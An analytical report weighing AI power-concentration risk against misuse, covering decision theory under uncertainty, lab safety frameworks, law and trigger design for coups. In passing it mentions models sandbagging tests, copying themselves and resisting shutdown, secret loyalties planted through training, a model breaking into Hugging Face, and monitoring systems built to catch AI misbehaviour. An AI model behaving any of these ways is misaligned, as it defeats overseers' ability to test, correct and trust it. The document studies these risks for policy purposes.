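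Narayanan and Kapoor compare reasoning from extreme outcomes to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal punishment is reason enough to believe in God. If extinction counts as an unfathomably large loss, preventing it comes before everything else, however weak the evidence. They think it would be "incredibly unwise" to make world-changing decisions this way. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates argues that averages mislead when uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude. Bates calculates a 1.6% risk of catastrophe from AI that escapes human control but prefers to present the whole range of possibilities.

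Presenting the whole range is good practice, but a funder still has to choose where the money goes. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that Pascal's Mugging has little to do with AI, because the probabilities people assign to disaster are far from tiny. The same is true here, where the extreme cases have a combined probability of 5%. The paper also points out that risk managers often have to rely on imprecise, contested probabilities from expert judgment. For example, the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large statistical trials to rely on.

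A 5% chance is too large for Pascal's Mugging to be a good comparison, but the 5% came from an assumption about the shape of the distribution. The tail would be more credible if there were a specific reason to expect outcomes hundreds of times worse than the median. For power concentration, that reason is lock-in. If one group could hold power for centuries, the harm might be enormous, but if it fell within a few decades, as most dictatorships have, it would be more realistic to assume a limit on the harm. The case based on expected harm therefore depends mainly on the argument for lock-in, and nobody has tested several of that argument's premises.

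The worst cases of misuse need the same scrutiny. Most of the expected harm from engineered disease may come from the small chance of a pandemic far worse than any in history. Uplift trials provide little evidence about that chance because they help estimate how many people could make a pathogen, not how many people it would kill.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

Even a careful estimate depends on an argument that might contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed how to include that possibility:

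P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A report's estimate of the risk of a catastrophe is only the probability of that catastrophe if the report's reasoning is sound. Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that its reasoning is wrong, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error.

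Their main example was the fear that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. One safety analysis used about 30 steps to calculate a risk of roughly two in a billion per year. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the analysis would have about a 0.3% chance of being wrong, which is far higher than the risk it calculated. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the same reasoning to a later collider, for which one physicist spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰, a number so small that no human argument is reliable enough to support it.

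The possibility that an argument is wrong can lower an estimate of the risk of power concentration, but only to a limited extent. If there is a 50% chance that the reasoning behind Davidson's 10% estimate is badly flawed, and the risk would then be 1%, the overall estimate falls to 5.5%. Even if a flaw meant there was no risk, the estimate would be 5%. To bring it down to 0.1%, someone would have to be at least 99% sure that Davidson's argument fails, which is a strong claim about something nobody can test.

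The formula also limits how far a reassuring argument can lower the estimate. An objector might put the chance of a coup at one in 10,000, because competing developers have always caught up within months. Suppose that argument is 90% likely to be sound and the risk is 5% if it is not. The overall probability is then about 0.5%, fifty times the objector's figure. Doubt about an argument therefore lowers high estimates and raises very low ones, but has little effect on those in between. Ord and colleagues note that it might turn 10% into 10.001%.

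For biological misuse, argument error is more likely to raise the estimate, because the starting figure is low. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a major human-caused epidemic at 0.3% a year, but there is a 10% chance that the reasoning is wrong, in which case the risk is 3%. The overall figure rises to 0.57%. The reasoning could plausibly be wrong because it relies on trials of AI from mid-2025, or because it assumes that people who lack laboratory skill will continue to lack it.

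Testing reduces this kind of error but doesn't eliminate it. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. They worked in a mature experimental science and knew the stakes were high. A model of biological risk with good data on laboratory work could fail the same way if it left out an easier route to an attack.

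Ord and colleagues recommend using several independent arguments, so that the conclusion survives if one of them fails. The case that the Large Hadron Collider won't produce a dangerous black hole has three such arguments. The case for worrying about an AI-enabled coup gets only some of this protection from describing several routes, since they all depend on much more capable AI. The case for worrying about misuse may be better protected, since biology and hacking require different skills and leave different kinds of evidence.

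### When the odds are unknown

The arguments so far treat weak evidence as a reason to change a number, but it might instead be a reason to report something other than a single number. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) imagines a player who has seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. The evidence guarantees only one star in six, so the player can be 17% confident that a star will come up. Up to four sides might have stars, so the plausibility of a star is 67%. Judging only from the three visible sides, the player might put the probability at 33%.

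Lohn suggests asking experts for three numbers that add up to one: how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe, how strong it is against one, and how much remains unknown. An expert who answers 0.25, 0.75 and 0 has good evidence that a catastrophe is unlikely, while one who answers 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996 has almost no evidence either way. Both sets of answers are compatible with a probability of 25%, because in each case the evidence against a catastrophe is three times as strong as the evidence for one.

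This describes the evidence gap better than a lower probability does. Experts surveyed by Saeri, Graham and colleagues gave misuse and power concentration similar chances of causing a catastrophe. They might have had much more evidence for one estimate than for the other, but asking only for probabilities would not reveal that. But Lohn's numbers don't determine what to do about a mostly unknown danger, because that depends on whether unknown odds are a disadvantage in themselves.

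Ellsberg, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), found that many people prefer bets with known odds to bets with unknown odds. In one example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in an unknown mixture. Most people would rather bet $100 on red, which has a known one-in-three chance, than on black. They would also rather bet on "black or yellow", which has a known two-in-three chance, than on "red or yellow". The first choice suggests that they think red is more likely than black, and the second suggests the opposite, so no set of probabilities fits both.

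These choices violate the statistician Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle. In each pair, the two bets pay the same amount if the ball is yellow, so yellow shouldn't affect which bet a person prefers. Without yellow, both pairs offer the same choice between red and black. Someone who picks red the first time should therefore pick "red or yellow" the second time.

Ellsberg proposed a formula that fits the common pattern. It scores each action by a weighted average of its expected result under the best guess about the odds and its expected result under the worst odds that still seem reasonable. The best guess gets less weight when there is less confidence in it.

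The formula can support either side, depending on what the funder cares about, although it seems at first to favor the objection because money spent on biosecurity seems to have more predictable results. Suppose the two catastrophes would be equally bad. The chance of a catastrophe from misuse is known to be 10%. The best guess for power concentration is also 10%, but anything from 1% to 30% is reasonable. A grant can reduce either chance by a tenth, and the funder gives equal weight to the best guess and the worst case.

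Misuse is the better choice for a funder who wants to be sure of making a difference, because work on it is certain to reduce risk by one percentage point. Work on power concentration would reduce risk by one point if the best guess is right, but by only 0.1 points if the true risk is 1%. The average of the two is 0.55 points.

If the funder wants to limit the total danger, power concentration is the better choice. On the best guess, the two risks add up to 19 points after either grant. In the worst case, where the risk from power concentration starts at 30%, they add up to 39 points if the money goes to reducing misuse and 37 if it goes to reducing power concentration. Averaging the best guess with the worst case gives 29 points for the misuse grant and 28 for the power concentration grant. The worst case here is that the danger is large, but if the funder were judging a grant's effectiveness,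 the worst case would be that the danger is small.

Ellsberg's formula applies to the overall results of an action, so the second calculation is probably closer to what he meant. A government responsible for the whole country should probably use that calculation. An individual donor may care more about achieving something definite, and could reasonably prefer the first.

People also disagree about whether anyone should be averse to unknown odds. A supporter of Savage's rules would object that this aversion counts the worst possibilities twice, since the best guess already includes them. Ellsberg replies that people know how little their best guess is based on and want some protection in case it is badly wrong. He reports that some economists obeyed the rules. Savage broke them when Ellsberg tested him, and the statistician Howard Raiffa broke them by instinct but felt guilty.

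Raiffa thought that people who break the rules might just need more practice. Ellsberg mentions that some of Raiffa's experiments let students flip a coin to choose a color. With the 90-ball urn, someone who lets a coin decide between black and yellow has a one in three chance of winning, whatever the mixture. Those are the same known odds as a bet on red, so paying extra to avoid the unknown mixture looks like a mistake. But the coin flip works only because more black balls mean equally fewer yellow ones, and a funder has no second danger that is certain to be small whenever the risk of a coup is large.

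Ellsberg claimed that thoughtful people keep the preference after reflection, but he did not claim to have settled whether it is rational. He also warned that his formula favors familiar actions over new ones, and that confidence in the familiar may come from ignoring "treacherous possibilities". A funder might make this mistake with AI misuse, treating biological risk as a known danger because the laboratory trials have precise results, even though nobody knows how many people would attempt an attack.

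### The untested links side by side

Each of these arguments depends on how much of a danger remains untested, so the comparison has to include every step that leads to each harm. The table covers biological attacks, hacking intended to cause mass casualties, and AI-enabled coups.

| Link | Biological attack | Destructive hacking | AI-enabled coup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone wants to do it | Past attacks very rare; effect of AI on numbers unknown | Thieves and spies common; killers rare | Ambitious leaders common; willingness to use AI unknown |
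| AI helps them plan | Uplift trials | Records of real thefts | No established test |
| AI does or guides the main work | One large laboratory trial, with 2025 models and harmless substitutes | Practice networks and real break-ins | Tests of hacking and AI research; nothing public on commanding an army |
| They obtain the means | Capability tests of one part | Capable models available to download | Depends on armies replacing soldiers with machines |
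| The whole plan works | Untested | Observed for theft; untested for mass casualties | Observed only with human soldiers |
| Defenders fail to stop it | Rough arithmetic | Practice networks with AI defenders | Mostly argument |
| The harm is enormous | Natural epidemics show the possible scale | No example | Past dictatorships; lock-in supported only by argument |

The evidence gap is widest for planning and for the main work. For intent, it is small or even reversed, because many more people have tried to seize power than to start an epidemic.

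Hacking has the best data. Lohn notes that intrusions are common enough to provide statistics, although attackers' motives, new methods of attack and effects that spread through connected systems remain uncertain. But data about ordinary events may not help much in estimating the risk of extreme ones. The blogger titotal argues in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that figures on past terrorist attacks or on deaths caused by AI are mostly unreliable guides to the catastrophes that matter.

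Measuring a few steps also reduces the total uncertainty only modestly. Suppose the overall risk of a biological catastrophe is the product of seven factors, one for each step from intent to a failed public response, and each has an independent error of 0.5 on the logarithmic scale, or a factor of about three in either direction. The squared errors add, so the total error is 1.32. If trials removed the error from the planning and laboratory steps, the total would still be 1.12. To reach the 0.5 assumed for misuse in the worked comparison, researchers would have to remove the error from six of the seven steps.

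With an error of 1.12 for misuse, the discount for untested premises no longer reverses the order of the medians in that comparison. The medians become 28 units for misuse and 41 for power concentration, and the expected harms are about 121 and 258. The discount reverses the order only if the error for misuse is below about 0.8, which would require much better evidence than the trials have provided so far.

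An objector can fairly reply that the error for power concentration should be larger too, since a coup also has many untested steps. If it were 2 instead of 1.5, the median for power concentration would fall to 25 units, slightly below the 28 for misuse, but the expected harm from power concentration would still be higher, at about 209. The order of the medians therefore depends on how many untested steps an analyst counts in each chain and how uncertain each step is.

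## Whether policy should wait for a risk to be measurable

Under OpenAI's written policy, a risk must be measurable to be among those the company tracks most closely. Anthropic's policy mentions the balance of power, but so far the company tests only the part of that risk that is easiest to assess.

### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company decides which abilities to test for and what safeguards a model needs. OpenAI puts an ability in a "Tracked Category" only if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

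1. Plausible: someone can trace a causal path from the ability to severe harm.
2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests of abilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: the harm could include thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
4. Net new: the same people could not have caused the harm at the same scale or cost with the tools of about 2021.
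5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people would feel the harm at once, or nobody would have a feasible way to undo it.

Three kinds of ability qualify: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High threshold, which requires safeguards before release, and a Critical threshold, which requires them during development too. Another five abilities are "Research Categories", including a model's ability to underperform deliberately on tests and its ability to copy itself and resist shutdown. OpenAI promises to work on threat models and better tests for these five.

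Nuclear and radiological weapons are also a Research Category, and are an example of the measurability rule. OpenAI stopped tracking them in April 2025, although a nuclear weapon could cause severe harm. It explained that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, and it also cited physical barriers, such as the difficulty of getting fissile material.

Persuasion, which OpenAI removed at the same time, is much easier to measure. Hackenburg and colleagues tested it on nearly 77,000 people. OpenAI dropped it because its harms did not fit the criteria and many need society-wide solutions. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that a sufficiently persuasive AI could talk people out of stopping it, so the harm might become irreversible. The same worry applies to a ruler who uses AI propaganda to stay in power.

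OpenAI does not include power concentration in either group. Applying its criteria to an AI-enabled coup suggests that the difficulty of measuring the risk is only one of the obstacles to including it.

| Criterion | Would an AI-enabled coup meet it? |
|---|---|
| Plausible | Probably; Forethought's scenarios describe several causal paths |
| Measurable | Partly; tests cover hacking and AI research, but not whether an army's robots would obey an illegal order |
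| Severe | Unclear; a bloodless coup might cause no deaths and little economic damage |
| Net new | Yes, if the plotter could not have found enough human supporters |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Probably; people would feel the effects at once, and lock-in would make them permanent |

Better tests alone might therefore not be enough to add coups to the list. OpenAI would also have to count the loss of political freedom as a severe harm, which its current definition does not do.

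In a footnote to the framework, OpenAI accepts that major safeguards may be necessary against "harms that have never been realized". It therefore rejects the strongest version of the objection's fourth premise, that a danger deserves less weight because nobody has seen it happen. OpenAI requires an ability it can measure, even if the disaster that ability could cause is still hypothetical.

Of the abilities OpenAI tracks, AI self-improvement is the most relevant to a runaway lead. It becomes Critical if OpenAI has a superhuman AI researcher, or if it makes a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time needed in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI must then halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. But the danger OpenAI describes is people losing control of the AI, so these safeguards are not designed to stop an executive who keeps perfect control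 of such a system and uses it to overpower everyone else.

In August 2026, OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* to extend its framework to cover monitoring, alignment and security throughout training. In late September, it was still working on rules for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about the risk of a training run, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. OpenAI did not propose a category for power concentration in either document.

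### Anthropic's balance-of-power threshold

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* comes closer to covering it. One threshold concerns AI that could replace large teams of top researchers, or dramatically speed up their work, in fields where fast progress could disrupt the global balance of power. Anthropic's examples are energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself.

For now, Anthropic tests only AI research, partly because it is easier to assess than other fields. Anthropic also argues that faster AI research could quickly bring about all the other dangers, which would justify starting there even if the other fields were just as easy to test.

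The threshold is crossed if models can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It is also crossed if the pace of progress doubles, so that one year brings as much as two years did before, plausibly because of automated research and in a way that suggests further acceleration. METR's estimate for Anthropic was too close to a doubling to settle whether the pace had doubled, so the decision depends on judgment even with a numerical threshold and an outside study. Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

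In July, Anthropic clarified that the threshold would not be crossed if AI only kept progress at its usual pace while other sources of progress ran out. This makes sense for a threshold meant to detect runaway improvement, but a company could still gain power without crossing it, by pulling ahead if its AI kept it moving at the old speed while everyone else slowed down.

Anthropic recommends that once a model crosses the threshold, its developer should show that even insiders with the highest level of access could not use it to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require controls on everyone "up to and including the company's CEO". The recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow it alone because, it argues, if careful companies stopped while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace.

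Anthropic's attention to insiders is fairly new. In May 2025, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the security standard it applied to models with dangerous biological abilities. It reasoned that the few employees who could steal a model added little to a risk that came mainly from many outside users. That is reasonable for biological misuse, but in a coup plotted inside an AI company, those few employees would be the main danger.

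Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for suspicious behavior by staff or models. The search would also cover training that departs from the published constitution for its models, which might expose an attempt to plant a secret loyalty. However, the chief executive and one other officer make the final decision on whether Anthropic's risk assessment is adequate. The board and an independent trust see the assessment, and outside reviewers must examine it if the model is past the threshold and the public version omits important information. These checks are useful, but they would be stronger if someone other than the chief executive decided whether the controls on the chief executive were adequate.

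Another clause comes close to a trigger for power concentration. If Anthropic has a model past the threshold, or is about to have one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it promises to delay development as long as necessary to contain catastrophic risk. The promise lasts until Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. But Anthropic has to judge its own lead, often with little information about its competitors. A company that wanted to exploit its lead would also have no reason to adopt such a clause.

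### What the law requires companies to consider

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company complies with the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and with California's SB 53. It covers the four risks that every signatory to the EU Code must assess: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

SB 53 is narrower. It applies when a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon, escaped its developer's or user's control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A bloodless coup would not meet these criteria, and neither would a slow takeover by an elected leader, which is not a single incident.

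| Risk | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Anthropic's policy | EU Code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Tracked | Two thresholds | Required | Included |
| Nuclear weapons | Research Category | No threshold | Required | Included |
| Hacking | Tracked | No separate threshold | Required | Attacks without meaningful human oversight |
| AI escaping control | Several Research Categories | Threshold | Required | Included |
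| Manipulation | Dropped in 2025 | No threshold | Required | Not included |
| Power concentration | Not included | Balance of power mentioned in the research threshold | An example of a further risk | Not included |

The EU Code mentions concentration of power in an appendix, as an example of a further risk that companies might identify. Companies therefore have a reason to consider it, but no set of tests to run. SB 53 also protects employees who report catastrophic dangers, but a plan to plant a secret loyalty in an AI model might not fit the law's definition of a catastrophe. Someone who discovered such a plan might then have to rely on other laws for protection.

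A law can require a company to address a risk before the company knows how to measure it, as has happened with manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and has no levels for it comparable to those for hacking. It relies mainly on monitoring how people use its models after release. Regulators could treat power concentration the same way, by requiring companies to describe who can direct or retrain their best models and how anyone would notice abuse.

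### The case for demanding evidence

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly but think that people and organizations will determine how quickly it changes society. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this will lead to superintelligence. They call society's resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks.

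If change is gradual, governments should have more time to see a danger coming. Gradual change is plausible for an army, which has to order and test new weapons and train people to use them. The argument is less reassuring about AI companies, which can start using a new model for their own research on the day they finish training it.

Demanding evidence also protects people from harmful rules. Narayanan and Kapoor warned in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that limiting powerful AI to a few approved developers would concentrate power. The June withdrawal of Anthropic's models supports this concern, since a rule about hacking gave officials control over who could use them. Asking for evidence first is sensible because measures against misuse can worsen power concentration, and vice versa.

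Resilience is attractive because it doesn't depend on one forecast. Reliable backups help a hospital recover from an attack by a criminal, a foreign state or an escaped AI. For power concentration, the equivalent might be independent courts, a legislature with its own technical experts, and government computers that don't all depend on one company. These measures take years to put in place, so a government that favors resilience still has to start before the danger is obvious.

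### The case for acting earlier

Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to systematically neglect certain risks. Harms that are easy to measure or have happened before produce more evidence than harms that are diffuse or unprecedented. Companies also choose which of their findings to publish. The researchers point out that tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s used calls for more evidence to delay regulation.

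That history doesn't show that everyone who asks for evidence has a bad motive, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't speak for the industry. The point about companies controlling the evidence is stronger. A government that waits for public evidence is waiting for something the companies it regulates can withhold, as Anthropic's cuts to METR's findings show.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell want the first AI regulations to produce evidence about risks. They list 15 measures that would do this, including registering models, reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers and having outsiders assess risks. This partly answers the objection that policy should wait for evidence, since people who hold that view have a reason to support rules that provide it.

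The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by a group of experts chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma". AI changes faster than evidence about its risks arrives. Governments that act early may adopt ineffective or harmful rules, but waiting may leave people unprotected. The dilemma applies to both misuse and power concentration, but it is worse for power concentration because some of the most convincing evidence, such as an army refusing to obey its elected government, would arrive too late to use.

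OpenAI has recently argued for speed too. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, its head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), calls for mandatory national safety rules and says that waiting too long is now the greater risk. He also argues that public rules should reduce the concentration of power, because AI companies currently set most of their own rules. OpenAI's support is welcome, since it would have to follow these rules. But the proposals mostly concern testing, security, incident reports and independent assessment, and they would limit an ambitious executive only if the assessors also checked who could direct the company's AI.

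### What irreversibility changes

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed why it can be worth giving something up to keep a choice open. They considered whether to develop a natural area, for example by damming a valley. If people wait, they can still build the dam later, but they can't restore the valley once they have flooded it.

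Suppose building the dam now brings a benefit of 2 units in the first period. In the second period, the dam is equally likely to be worth 12 units more than the valley or 10 units less. That averages 1 unit more, so building now has an expected value of 3. Waiting loses the first 2 units but lets people learn which case they are in. They build if the dam is worth 12 more and keep the valley otherwise, so waiting has an expected value of 6.

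The benefit of keeping the choice open is called quasi-option value. If D is how much more the dam is worth than the valley in the second period, then

quasi-option value = average of (the larger of D and 0) − the larger of (average D) and 0

In the example, this is 6 − 1 = 5. It comes entirely from being able to use what people learn while they wait, so it would be zero if they learned nothing. It doesn't depend on a dislike of risk.

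For AI, the argument can favor acting early or waiting, depending on which is harder to undo. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a concentration of power is coming that would cause 100 units of harm. A precaution that prevents it costs 1 unit over the next three years and 10 units over the years after that. In three years, everyone will know whether the danger is real. If it is, and nobody has taken the precaution, there is a 30% chance that it will be too late to prevent the harm.

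- Take a precaution that people can withdraw: they pay 1 unit now and another 10 only if the danger is real, for an expected cost of 1 + 10% × 10 = 2.
- Wait for the evidence: the expected cost is 10% × (30% × 100 + 70% × 10) = 3.7.
- Take a precaution that nobody can withdraw: it costs 1 + 10 = 11, whatever the evidence shows.

With these numbers, the reversible precaution is the best choice and the irreversible one is the worst. Waiting would be better than the irreversible precaution even if a real danger were certain not to be stopped in time, because the expected loss from waiting would then be 10 units. If lock-in raised the harm to 1,000 units, however, the expected loss from waiting would be 30.7 units, much worse than that from even the irreversible precaution. As in the earlier comparison of expected harms, the result depends heavily on the argument for lock-in.

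The result also depends on whether the precaution works. If it prevented only half of the original harm, acting now would lead to a loss of 7.0 and waiting to a nearly identical loss of 7.2. Nobody knows how well an audit would detect a secret loyalty, so the case for expensive audits is weaker than the case for cheap ones.

Some proposed remedies are themselves hard to reverse. A developer that publishes a model's weights to spread power can't take them back if criminals start using them. A government that merges the leading AI projects to prevent misuse may struggle to split them up again, especially if the merged project's leaders gain political influence. Arrow and Fisher's argument supports extra caution about both.

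### Precautions, triggers and tests

Companies and legislatures can take cheap, reversible precautions now, without estimating when AI will be able to run an army. A company could log every change to how it trains its best models, require a second person to approve each one, and give outsiders access to the logs. A legislature could require that military AI refuse illegal orders, no matter who gives them.

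OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring system adds roughly 20% to the cost of the computing it monitors. But the company built the system to catch misbehavior by AI, and extending it to cover executives might cost much less than building a new one. The main additional expense would be paying people outside the chief executive's control to read the alerts.

If a precaution is easy to withdraw, someone plotting to seize power may be able to withdraw it too. Company policies are especially vulnerable because companies can rewrite them. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its commitment to reduce its own models' risks to acceptable levels regardless of what its competitors did. OpenAI allows itself to relax its requirements, under certain conditions, if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. A good precaution against power concentration would be easy for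 a legislature to repeal but hard for a chief executive or president to bypass.

The second response is to promise action if a stated sign appears. For example, on August 7, 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical level for hacking, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The company tightened security and slowed the model's development before confirming on September 1 that Astra met the threshold.

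The trigger worked in that a test result led a company to delay a valuable product, but the safeguards were not ready. In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update its framework before any model became Critical, but in August 2026 it was still promising the update. By then, a different OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring that model because it underestimated the model's abilities. Hacking is one of the best-measured AI risks, so a trigger for power concentration would probably be less timely.

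A rule to act whenever a danger can't be ruled out also works only if a safe model can pass the test. OpenAI can usually show that a weak model is bad at hacking, but no audit can yet show that a model has no hidden loyalty. A rule to stop whenever a hidden loyalty is possible would therefore stop every model indefinitely, and companies would soon ignore it.

The third response, and the easiest for both sides to accept, is to fund better tests. The money could pay for a public test of whether models refuse to help with a coup, or for regular comparisons of the best unreleased models at different companies. OpenAI already promises this kind of work for its Research Categories, and could add power concentration to them without claiming to know how to measure it. With better tests, waiting would also have some of the value that Arrow and Fisher described, since it helps only if people learn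 something in the meantime.

This approach doesn't protect anyone while the research is going on. It could also become an excuse for delay, as Casper and colleagues fear, unless the funder decides beforehand what it will do with each result. The three responses work best together because precautions reduce the chance that evidence comes too late, tests show where to set the triggers, and triggers commit people to act on the results.

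### A usable trigger for power concentration

A trigger is useful only if someone other than the possible plotter can see it and has the authority to respond. It also has to be rare enough in ordinary times that people take it seriously. These are some candidates for the main scenarios:

| Sign | What it might warn of | Who could check | Likely warning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company's unreleased models are far ahead of everyone else's | Secret build-out or a coup by hacking | Evaluators with access to several companies | Months, or less if progress is accelerating |
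| A few people can retrain a leading model without a record or a second approval | Secret loyalties | Outside auditors, with help from whistleblowers | Perhaps years, because the loyalty would still have to reach an army |
| An army orders armed AI systems that would obey one person's illegal orders | A coup by a head of state | Legislators, courts and contractors | Years, if they can see the contract |
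| Officials decide case by case who may use the best AI | A leader denying AI to opponents | Courts, journalists and AI companies | Unclear; a version of this happened in June 2026 |

The last sign could easily cause false alarms, as it would have in June, because not every such decision is the start of a coup. A more useful trigger might be a restriction that lasts more than, say, 30 days, at which point officials would have to publish their criteria and let a court review them.

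In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose a different kind of limit, on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They also say that competition helps prevent a concentration of power. Downes (2026), in a short commentary with the same title, thinks the proposal amounts to having no limits, because the limits would keep evolving. Even a firm limit of this kind would compare AI with people in general, so it would miss a case where one group had very capable AI and its opponents had none.

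A trigger based on one company's lead would do that, but it might come too late. METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks. In that time, a company moving at twice the normal pace would make about five months of normal progress. At nine times the normal pace, which Davidson's argument about a runaway lead requires, it would make nearly two years of progress. OpenAI's criterion has a similar delay. Three months at five times the 2024 pace would bring 15 months of progress before anyone could confirm that the acceleration had lasted.

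A trigger for acting on a runaway lead therefore has to be set well below the dangerous level, and evaluators need continuous access rather than occasional visits. For example, a company might have to admit outside monitors once its research reached 1.5 times its earlier pace. METR's estimate suggests that Anthropic has probably already passed that point. A false alarm would do modest harm if it led only to more monitoring, but much more if the company had to stop training.

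Early warning is more likely in the scenario of a president with a loyal robot army. Governments can't replace soldiers quickly, and each purchase of machines needs a budget, a contract and a description of whose orders the machines will follow. Legislators could ask for those documents without having to predict superintelligence, and they could withhold money until independent testers had confirmed that the machines refuse illegal orders. Some contracts could be kept secret, and a legislature loyal to the president might choose not to look. But the purchases could come to light years before the robots outnumbered the soldiers, while the people enforcing that condition still had soldiers who might obey them.
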